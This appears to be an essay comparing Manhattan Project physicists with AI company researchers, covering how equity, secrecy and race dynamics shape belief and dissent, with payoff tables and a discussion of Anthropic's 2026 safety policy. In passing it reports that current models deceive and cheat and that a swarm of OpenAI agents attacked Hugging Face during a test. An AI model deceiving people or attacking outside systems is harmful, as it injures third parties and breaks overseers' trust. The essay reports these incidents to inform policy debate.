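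The best test outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating, because tournaments assign sides at random. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021. The debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and estimated how likely various factual claims were to be true. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, one claim was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win the same debate in other rooms. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

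Opposing debaters differed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 points on which side would win. Neither gap closed after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. At the two online tournaments, the researchers raised the prize for some debaters from 5 euros to 50. This had no visible effect on factual beliefs, and the small drop in overconfidence about winning could have been due to chance. The researchers found only weak signs of bias in how the debaters split money between charities.

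These effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies. Neutral adjudicators' answers to the same factual questions fell between those of the two sides, so each side had moved by perhaps 3 or 4 points. A shift of that size could turn a researcher's 10 percent estimate into 6 or 7 percent, though it would hardly matter to somebody who began at 50. Debaters only hold a side for an hour or two, so a job that lasts for years might do more. But debaters are trying to win, while most researchers do technical work that doesn't involve defending the company.

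### What a financial stake does

In a few experiments, people could earn money by taking a side. In one that Schwardmann and colleagues summarise, 99 people played a game about financial advice, and some stood to earn a commission for recommending a particular investment. They were 17 percentage points more likely to pick that investment for themselves. In another, 688 people took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. According to Imperfect Cognitions (2020), a blog where the researchers described their work, this made people about 6 points more confident in their own results, and they backed that confidence with bets.

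An AI researcher may often tell recruits, journalists or worried relatives that her company is responsible. She earns no commission for saying so, but her shares are worth more if people believe her.

By contrast, an older experiment suggests that a large payment can change belief less than a small one. In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than an unpaid group did, on a scale from −5 to 5. Those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. The usual interpretation is that $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie, so people could keep thinking the task was dull, whereas people who had lied for $1 felt better if they came to believe what they had said.

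If the same thing happens at work, a very well-paid researcher may have less need to persuade herself than a modestly paid one, because she can admit that she is there for the money. The physicists earned ordinary salaries and could not give that reason, so they would have needed a better one. The evidence is thin, since each comparison involved only 40 people and the published results are not detailed enough to calculate a standardised effect. But it is a reason not to assume that a bigger payment always produces a bigger change of mind.

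*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) reports the experiment closest to owning shares. The researchers recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election and randomly assigned 1,036 of them to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth $50 or $100. These participants could trade for up to seven weeks and had incentives to follow the prices. The researchers gave them no political material and asked about politics in separate surveys, so that they would not connect the assets with the political questions.

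The assets changed how people voted. In the comparison group, 36 percent voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, and 25 percent for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. Among those who received assets, the right's share was 4 to 5 percentage points lower and the left's 4 to 6 percentage points higher. The difference in voting intentions was still there a year later.

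Progress towards peace tends to raise share prices, so Jha and Shayo tested whether participants were voting for financial gain. They cashed in some participants' assets before election day, so that these people no longer stood to gain from the result, but the effect on their votes was at least as strong. The participants seem to have started following the financial news and thinking harder about what the conflict cost the economy. They also became more willing to accept specific concessions for peace, but did not move to the left on taxes and welfare.

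A $50 stake was too small to tempt anyone to change their vote for the money, so the experiment is little evidence of whether $20 million would. Nor did the voters necessarily become biased, since trading may have taught them something true about the cost of conflict. The effect on attention does carry over to AI. A researcher who checks her company's share price each morning will learn a lot about what a slowdown would cost investors, but much less about a catastrophe, which most investors are not trying to predict.

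### Stock options and silence

The best evidence on employees' shares concerns behaviour rather than belief. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined the stock options that American companies gave ordinary staff while misreporting their finances. According to Fortune (2017), the study covered 663 firms that faced lawsuits over their accounts between 1996 and 2011. The magazine CFO reports that these firms granted ordinary staff options worth 2.49 percent of their shares while the misreporting lasted, against 1.62 percent at comparable firms. The figure was 1.37 percent at firms where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44 percent, or 78 percent more, at firms where nobody did.

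The evidence suggests that options kept employees quiet, since exposing the fraud would have made the options worthless. Fortune's report that grants fell by 32 percent once the misreporting stopped is consistent with this. But the researchers did not assign the options at random, and Richard Sloan (2016), in a reply in the same journal, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several ways. A company that grants many options may differ from others in how it hires or how fast it is growing, and either could affect whether anybody reports a fraud. The lawsuits also leave out every company that was never caught.

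Options might even encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a conference paper, sets out the argument that long-term shareholders want to stop a fraud before it grows, so staff who own stock should be more willing to report it. That sounds sensible for an employee who plans to hold her shares for ten years, but one whose options vest next spring would probably prefer the fraud to come to light after that.

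None of this shows that the options changed what anybody believed. A clerk who books sales that never happened usually knows it, and if money keeps her quiet, it has changed only her behaviour. An AI researcher can't check the chance of a catastrophe against records, so one who would rather not speak can more easily decide that there is little to worry about.

### Oppenheimer and the sweet problem

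The physicists owned no shares, but their judgement was swayed too. A deadline like the one that kept Feynman from thinking about his reasons can affect people without changing their opinions, because it leaves them no time to form any.

Robert Wilson, who had brought his Princeton team to Los Alamos because he feared a German bomb, half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered. He stayed until the bombings and later regretted not leaving. Leaving would have meant abandoning people he had recruited, a few weeks before the test they had spent two years preparing.

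Rotblat listed scientific curiosity among the reasons scientists stayed, and its most famous expression is Oppenheimer's. He said that "when you see something that is technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. Oppenheimer was mainly explaining his views on the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote the remark as a confession about Hiroshima. He did say that the atomic bomb had gone the same way.

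In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and he signed a statement warning that it might become a weapon of genocide. He dropped his opposition in 1951, after Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. His earlier opposition was one of the complaints against him at a 1954 hearing to decide whether he could keep his security clearance. He told the hearing that the 1949 plan had made little technical sense, so one could also argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it, but that the new design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

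His remark is odd because the moral objection in the 1949 statement did not depend on whether the design was any good. A hydrogen bomb that works is a greater threat to civilians than one that doesn't, so if anything the objection should have grown stronger in 1951. By his own account it gave way, even though he was earning nothing from the weapon.

Oppenheimer's testimony has to be read with some care, because he was defending himself against people who thought he had obstructed the programme, possibly out of disloyalty, and it suited him to present his change of mind as a technical matter. He was also describing the war years nine years later. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, thinks fear of the Nazis and ambition were both genuine motives for Oppenheimer, and sees self-justification in his later remarks about the work. That may be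 right, but self-justification is still evidence of what he expected an audience to accept, and he evidently thought it would accept a beautiful solution as a justification.

The same thing could easily happen in AI. A researcher might object to a risky way of training models while it doesn't work, then find the objection harder to hold on to once it does. The technical success will probably also raise the value of her shares, but Oppenheimer's testimony suggests that she might have changed her mind even if she had owned none.

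### Employees who expect disaster and stay

Some of the best-paid researchers are plainly worried, which suggests that money doesn't work mainly by making people less afraid. Nielsen, who has worked on AI and spent two years at Los Alamos in the 1990s on research unrelated to weapons, described meeting a senior person from a well-known AI start-up at a party who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why they then worked at an AI company, they answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

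This is a single anonymous remark from a party, and it may have been partly a joke. Nielsen calls it an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several times. Still, other people have said similar things about the danger under their own names. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, at least twice the median in the 2023 survey, which set no time limit and counted outcomes short of extinction.

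Money might have lowered Hubinger's estimate. He might have said 20 percent if he worked at a university, and nobody could prove otherwise. But the effects in the debating experiments were too small to turn a frightening number into a comfortable one, and Samuel Marks says that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. Senior people have usually been there longer and so own more equity. If equity reduced concern in proportion to its value, one would expect senior people to be less worried. They could be more worried because they have better information, or because people who joined the company when it was small did so out of existing concern.

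A high estimate may also make a researcher's own work seem more important, and it may help her career at a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. The incentive could therefore push estimates up as well as down, so it is a poor explanation for any particular number.

The effect on action is easier to believe, and the person at the party more or less admitted it. One might think that somebody who expected the world to end would stop caring about shares that vest in four years, but the arithmetic doesn't work out that way. If the yearly risk is constant, then:

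chance of surviving 4 years = (chance of surviving 10 years)^0.4

Someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent has a 96 percent chance of being alive to collect her shares in four years, so she should value them only 4 percent less than a colleague who sees no danger. Even if she puts the chance at 50 percent, she should value them only 24 percent less. She can therefore hold a belief that would horrify most people and still have most of her financial reason to stay.

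She may also think that her leaving would change nothing. If the company replaced her within a month, the danger would be the same and she would be poorer. A researcher doesn't have to be greedy to find this argument convincing. Nielsen says he finds it tempting but thinks Rotblat's life shows it is wrong, because Rotblat did not expect his leaving to affect the bomb project but went on to help found Pugwash. One case can't settle the question, since others may have left quietly and changed nothing.

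Money probably mostly affects how people justify their work. Nielsen says he often meets people who are worried about AI and work on it anyway. Some of their reasons sound carefully thought out, but too many sound self-serving or self-deceiving. The person at the party is the least self-deceived of them. They offered no theory about why the world was better off with them in the job because, like the volunteers Festinger and Carlsmith paid $20, they were paid enough not to need one.

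A better-sounding reason is harder to judge. A researcher might say that her company is more careful than its rivals, or that she can do more good from inside. Either could be true, but a person with a lot of unvested stock would also want them to be true. Part of the debaters' bias came from putting more effort into arguments for their own side. Similarly, anyone who works at an AI company will hear the arguments for working there more often, and in better versions, than the arguments against.

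In the debating study, experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs less than novices did, but they were no less inclined to overrate the strength of their own side. If AI researchers are similar, their expertise partly protects their estimates of what a model can do or how likely it is to go wrong. It gives much less protection to the belief that their own company should build the model, which is what keeps worried researchers in their jobs.

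## Reasons for carrying on: an enemy at war and a rival in the market

A researcher's pay may explain why a reason for staying appeals to her, but the reason can still be sound. Judging it requires asking what fact would undermine it and whether anyone could learn that fact. The physicists mainly said that Germany might get the bomb first, that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and that the decision belonged to an elected government. AI researchers usually say that a less careful company or China would build the technology anyway, that safety research has to happen where the most advanced models are, and that the products already do good.

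### The German bomb

Fear of a German bomb was a good reason to start work in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best theoretical physicists alive, had stayed in Germany. But that reason would no longer hold if Germany wasn't building a bomb.

By the summer of 1942 German officials had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, the Allied team looking for German atomic research, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers there and saw that Germany was years behind. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), he recalled telling an army major it was good that America would not have to use its bomb. The major replied that if America had such a weapon, it was going to use it.

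Most of the physicists did not hear about the evidence found at Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb, but on 8 May 1945 everybody knew that Germany had surrendered. The German threat was no longer a reason to continue. Rotblat, who had learned early that there was no German bomb, had already left, and work at Los Alamos sped up.

Before Germany surrendered, other reasons for building the bomb had begun to replace the need to defeat Hitler. Wilson later recalled calling a meeting at Los Alamos, some months before the surrender, to discuss what the bomb would do to the world. Oppenheimer argued that the laboratory had to finish it before the war ended. Otherwise governments would set up the United Nations without knowing that the bomb existed, and the next war would begin with atomic weapons. Wilson found this convincing. The argument may have been right, but it also gave someone who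 had joined because of Hitler a reason to stay after Hitler was dead.

### Japan and the President

After May 1945 the usual reason for carrying on was that the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and spare the lives that an invasion, planned for 1 November, would cost. That argument fails if Japan was about to surrender anyway, or would have surrendered after a warning, a demonstration of the bomb, or a promise that it could keep its Emperor.

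The physicists could not check any of this. American codebreakers were reading messages in which Japan's foreign minister sought Soviet help to end the war but rejected unconditional surrender, and the laboratories did not see them. In 1946 the government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 without the bomb or an invasion, which historians have disputed ever since. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two bombings, which makes it hard to say what caused the surrender. Nobody could therefore have proved a physicist wrong for relying on this reason in July 1945, though he could accept it without supporting the bombing of a city without warning. Most voters in the Chicago poll wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender first.

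Many physicists also said that the decision was not theirs. In a June 1945 report to the government, Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence recommended using the bomb but said that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems it raised. There is a lot to be said for leaving such decisions to elected leaders, but the argument would fail if those leaders were deciding without the relevant facts.

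Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb until he became President on 12 April 1945, and Stimson first briefed him fully on 25 April. Only a few members of Congress knew what they were paying for, and the public knew nothing. The physicists lived under that secrecy, so they could see part of the problem at the time, but they could not foresee that the chain of command would keep their petition from the President.

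AI researchers can hardly use this reason, because no government ordered their companies' models. At most they can say that the American government has declined to slow the work down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

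### Objectors who became competitors

Former employees told Nolan that the seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. If the main account is right, the founders were dissenters. They then started a company that builds the same kind of system, which no physicist who left Los Alamos could have done.

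In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the danger depends on how people build AI, so a careful company could lower it for the whole industry. He calls this a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that while a leading company has more influence over the others, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

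This reason would fail if Anthropic's existence did more to speed up the race than to improve everyone's conduct. There is some evidence on each side. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But in Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder, if the total danger at a given level of effort stays the same. Every company in the model is equally careful, though, so it can't measure what an unusually careful one would add.

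In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to the top. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

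Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff saw the danger and still wanted to get there first, which is close to what the founders had said about OpenAI. Nobody can rerun the last five years without Anthropic, so the founders' reason may never be disproved, even if it is wrong.

### Two firms and one market

A simple payoff table shows why stopping is harder for a firm than for a government with no close rival. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. Each can race, or it can pace itself so that safety work keeps up. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it takes 90 and leaves the other 10. A catastrophe would destroy the market for both. The chance of one is zero if both pace, 20 percent if one races, and 40 percent if both do. Each firm's result is:

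expected payoff = share of the market × (1 − chance of catastrophe)

| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A paces | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 8, B gets 72 |
| Firm A races | A gets 72, B gets 8 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B paces, A gets 72 by racing and 50 by pacing. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 8 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 30 each, although they could have had 50 each and no catastrophe if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the nuclear arms race as the classic example.

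Whether AI is one depends on the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if one firm races and 75 percent if both do. A firm that races alone now expects 45, which is less than the 50 it would get if both paced. But if its rival races, it expects 5 from pacing and 12.5 from racing. Each firm would rather pace as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind, which makes cooperation sensible for each of them.

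With these market shares, a firm whose rival shows restraint stops racing only when the chance of catastrophe from being the only one racing exceeds about 44 percent. Most people would want it to stop long before that. The threshold is so high because the table includes only the firm's own market, not other people's lives.

Researchers disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would make restraint more attractive. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states and find that each does better by pausing once losing control looks bad enough compared with the prize. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice, because a player who waits does nothing to prevent it and suffers it all the same. The answer depends on whether one player's restraint lowers the danger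 for everyone. In the table above, one firm's restraint lowers the danger from 40 percent to 20, but that firm loses most of its market.

Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order, and once Germany was no longer a competitor, no other country was close enough to take the lead. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949. Officials already worried about the Soviets, as Groves apparently was, would have said that stopping only postponed the problem. Even so, the government would have had years to reconsider, while an AI company that stops alone may have only months.

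AI companies can't easily agree to stop together either. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American competition law could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government can change the incentives for every firm at once, which is why the employees addressed their letter on pacing to Washington.

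A table with one move leaves out how firms watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Danger appears when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader stops at some point to wait for safety or its rival to catch up. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a longer lead before its rival notices.

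Gan tries to quantify how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe. In his example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the rule. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the figures illustrate his argument rather than estimate the real danger. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

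In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is very different from a company, but the result suggests that a firm may be more likely to take safety risks when it is losing its lead.

### What the companies did in 2026

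Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and committed the company to pausing if it fell short of them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional commitment.

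Anthropic's explanation follows the payoff table. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet when Anthropic gave up the promise, it wrote that the situation it described had not arisen and was only likely enough to prepare for.

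In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, an Anthropic employee pointed out that the policy had always let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. If he is right, some of those staff may have relied on that promise when deciding whether to work there.

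Anthropic's new policy still allows for delay in two situations. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it either loses its lead or can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. In a close race with at least one careless company, when a worried researcher would most want a pledge, neither condition applies, and the policy requires published risk reports but no delay.

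Seven months later the company's chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to help build its successors and because, during a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

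Anthropic took only one of his three steps on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators. The other two steps were coordination among companies in democratic countries and an attempt at agreement with governments such as China's. This is what one would expect from someone who believes the payoff table. It also exposed him to the charge in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* that regulation would protect established companies from new ones, which could be true even if he is right about the danger.

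In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But no single event is likely to establish that in the way that Germany's surrender settled the question of a German bomb.

According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the Hugging Face attack, slowed other development, and paused work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI said in August that the pause in training models for release had lasted two weeks, and it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

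These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without losing its place, but they are a poor test of the race argument. OpenAI was repairing its own failure and expected to resume, and a few weeks is too short for most rivals to catch up. Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back releases. Holding back a release is easier than slowing research, but a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it, as Hugging Face found.

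### Whether rivals are as close as people fear

American politicians treat the danger from China as obvious. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect control of AI. The article itself disputes the idea of a race to be won at all costs.

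Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) replies more concretely that America had about ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one or two years, and that the proposed safety rules were too small to threaten that lead. This is a good answer to people who oppose any regulation, but it applies less to a serious slowdown.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones by training on their models' output, copying proven methods or stealing secrets. By that estimate, following American companies has closed about half the gap. A slower America would give Chinese companies less to follow, so limits on American companies would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

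These estimates count against the strongest version of the argument, in which China takes whatever America gives up, but they don't remove the rivalry. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei wants America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, partly through limits on chip exports. Goudsmit could read the German papers because Allied troops had taken Strasbourg. No one will get a similar look at China's laboratories, so researchers will have to act on estimates of how far behind China is.

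The fear is better founded when the competitors are American. Anyone at Anthropic can see that OpenAI, Google and xAI keep releasing models, and can reasonably expect them to continue if Anthropic stops. But this shows only that one company's restraint would achieve less than a common rule. It is not evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and researchers at several companies can't all be right in believing that about their own.

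### Safety research at the frontier

Amodei's best argument for working on the most advanced models is that the dangers are easier to study in them. He compares research on the alignment of early models (whether they do what their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors.

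This reason would fail if outsiders could do the same research, or if safety work made little difference at the companies' current speed. The evaluators Anthropic is letting in will test whether outsiders can do the research. But their access does not make them independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

In Gan's example, each company initially uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety. Raising that to 25 percent at every company cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent, a much smaller reduction than if the companies slowed down together. These figures depend on assumed returns to safety research, and a breakthrough could reduce the risk further. But a safety researcher who broadly accepts Gan's result has a reason to want a slower pace as well as a larger team.

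### Products that do good

The physicists had no customers during the war, and the unfinished bomb did not improve anyone's life. AI researchers can point to benefits that already exist, because people use AI products every day to write, study and program. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

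The current benefits come from existing models and would continue if the next model arrived late. Slowing down might even help customers. In Gan's example, a company spends half its computing power on developing better models and 45 percent on serving customers, so cutting research would free some chips to serve customers. A company might answer that customers leave when a rival has a better model, but that repeats the race argument.

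The cures are a stronger reason to carry on, because each year of delay could mean more deaths. Waiting would still be justified if the risk it avoided outweighed the cures it postponed, but nobody can measure either with much confidence. Amodei's own family has suffered because a cure came too late, and he still thinks it would be worth slowing down to gain an extra year or two. A colleague who cites the cures as a reason to keep the present pace would need to explain why Amodei is wrong.

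## Which setting makes dissent and changes of mind harder

Equity may make dissent and changes of mind harder than wartime secrecy did, because it gives people a financial reason to feel comfortable about their work. Secrecy may have been the greater obstacle, because it put objectors at risk and kept them apart. Or the two groups may have too little in common for anyone to tell.

### Whether equity is worse

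The argument against equity is that a researcher who owns shares gets richer if AI development continues, which gives her a motive to believe that continuing is safe. She has that motive every day she works at the company, and unlike the race against Germany, it has no end date. If this is right, fewer researchers will change their minds, and those who do will be slower to act.

The experiments with negotiators and debaters give some support to the claim about belief. They suggest that having a side biases people, though the bias is probably too weak to reassure a researcher who is already badly frightened.

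Like AI researchers with equity, the physicists had a daily reward, in their case absorbing problems and brilliant colleagues. Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" work suggests that this could be enough to weaken a moral objection. Equity differs mainly in that its value rises with the company's success and people may lose some of it by leaving.

Germany's surrender prompted less dissent among the physicists than one might expect, and work at Los Alamos sped up afterward. The end of the whole war had more effect, and that autumn scientists at the project's main sites formed associations and lobbied Congress against a bill that they thought would leave atomic energy under military control. AI researchers have no comparable end date, and they often receive a new grant when their equity finishes vesting.

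AI staff with large stakes have dissented publicly in far greater numbers than the physicists did before Hiroshima, which counts against the argument's conclusion. About 150 physicists and their colleagues signed a secret petition, while more than 1,100 people signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI. In late February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. It had about 225 signers early on, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, and more than 450, about half of them anonymous, when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By 10 March it had nearly 900, according to Nolan (2026), *Google and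 OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. More than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees had already warned their chief executive that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage", according to Paoli (2025), *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*.

These numbers contradict the claim that equity makes public dissent harder than wartime secrecy did. They are weaker evidence that equity has no effect. Google's parent company employs about 190,000 people, so the 900 signers are fewer than one in 200 of the combined workforce, though most of that workforce does not build AI. At Chicago, roughly three in ten of the academic staff signed under their own names.

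Many of the AI signers also asked for something that would cost them little, since Google's share price probably wouldn't fall much if the company refused to help the Pentagon with surveillance. The pacing letter is better evidence against the argument, because a slowdown would reduce the value of the signers' shares, but one more signature barely changes the chance of a slowdown. Anyone who resigns with unvested shares is certain to lose them, and far fewer people have resigned than signed.

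A count of dissenters also can't show how many more there would have been without equity. The physicists worked under rules against speaking that AI researchers do not face, so AI researchers would probably speak out more even if their equity held many of them back.

### Whether war and secrecy were worse

The wartime setting may have made dissent harder because the government could prosecute people who talked, and security officers treated objectors as possible spies. Secrecy also limited what scientists could learn and whom they could talk to. That would have reduced changes of mind as well as dissent, since people seldom revise a belief without new information or somebody to argue with.

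As far as anyone knows, the government never prosecuted a scientist on the project for a moral objection. But no scientist tested the threat of prosecution by going to a newspaper. Most people who talked carelessly got a reprimand, while Groves looked for evidence against Szilard. A scientist thinking of protesting could not know which treatment to expect.

There is firmer evidence that security officers treated the atomic scientists with suspicion. They compiled a thick, largely false file on Rotblat and had some suspected spies drafted. An AI company can investigate leaks and dismiss people, as OpenAI did in October, but it can't have them drafted.

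How much people knew depended on where they worked. The scientists at Chicago understood the bomb well enough to write the Franck Report, though they knew nothing of Japan's secret messages about ending the war. More than 50,000 workers came to Hanford, but only a handful understood their true mission, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *Ended the War*. Workers who did not know that Hanford made plutonium could not object to it. *Prof. Albright's memoir of the Manhattan Project* describes very little contact between the construction workers and the people in Richland, the town for future plant operators.

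AI researchers and the public both know what AI companies make, but confidentiality agreements keep some of the evidence inside the companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the AI employees who published the "right to warn" letter in 2024 offered few details.

The wartime workers may not have minded the secrecy. Michele Gerber, a historian of Hanford, told the Nuclear Museum that Americans of the 1940s trusted their government far more than Americans do now and would work in secret without feeling distrust. If she is right, the rules may have suppressed very little dissent, because few people wanted to object.

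Among the atomic scientists at Chicago, there was clearly more disagreement than open dissent. In a poll there, 85 percent voted for something other than the fastest route to Japan's surrender, nearly three times the share who signed Szilard's petition. Some of the gap must come from people who never saw the petition or who had practical reasons for wanting a demonstration.

### Whether the record can decide

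The two groups differ in size, period, the alternatives open to their members and what the public knew about their work. Any of these differences could affect how many people object, and with only two groups to compare, nobody can tell which did.

Percentages partly correct for the difference in size between the two groups, although the AI figures rest on guesses about how many employees do technical work. The difference in period is harder to correct for. The physicists had three weeks between the first successful test and Hiroshima, whereas AI researchers have had four years since ChatGPT's release to see what their products do. Historians have also had eighty years to collect evidence about the physicists. Szilard's petition stayed secret until 1958 and Rotblat kept his reasons private until 1985, so a count of dissenters made in 1946 would have missed most of them. Some AI researchers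 may likewise have objected in a meeting last year, or left quietly, and may not say so publicly for decades.

Both groups had somewhere else to work, though an AI researcher who moves to a rival company may end up doing the same work she objected to.

Nobody outside the project could respond to the physicists' concerns because the government had kept the bomb secret. A fair comparison should include the public's ignorance as part of the wartime setting.

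The sceptic is right that comparing these two groups can't measure how far equity changes belief. But it doesn't take a statistical comparison to see that the army stopped people from circulating a petition at Oak Ridge, or that Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months. The obstacles to each form of dissent are visible enough to compare:

| | Manhattan Project scientists | AI company researchers | Where it is harder |
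|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting inside | Compton passed objections on, but the officials above him had largely made up their minds | Chief executives need scarce researchers, and some have changed policies that staff opposed | The Manhattan Project, because objections had to go through people who rejected them |
| Speaking outside | The Espionage Act covered the subject, and newspapers had agreed to avoid it | Contracts protect company secrets, but staff can usually give an opinion in public | The Manhattan Project, because an objector risked prison and had no audience |
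| Organising | The army restricted meetings and stopped a petition | Staff of rival companies can sign the same letter within days, often anonymously | The Manhattan Project, because critics often did not know about each other |
| Leaving | Nobody lost equity, but a young man could lose his draft deferment and a foreigner could attract suspicion | Nobody needs permission, but people forfeit their unvested shares | AI companies for recent recruits, who forfeit most; the Manhattan Project for others, because long-serving AI staff can live on vested shares |
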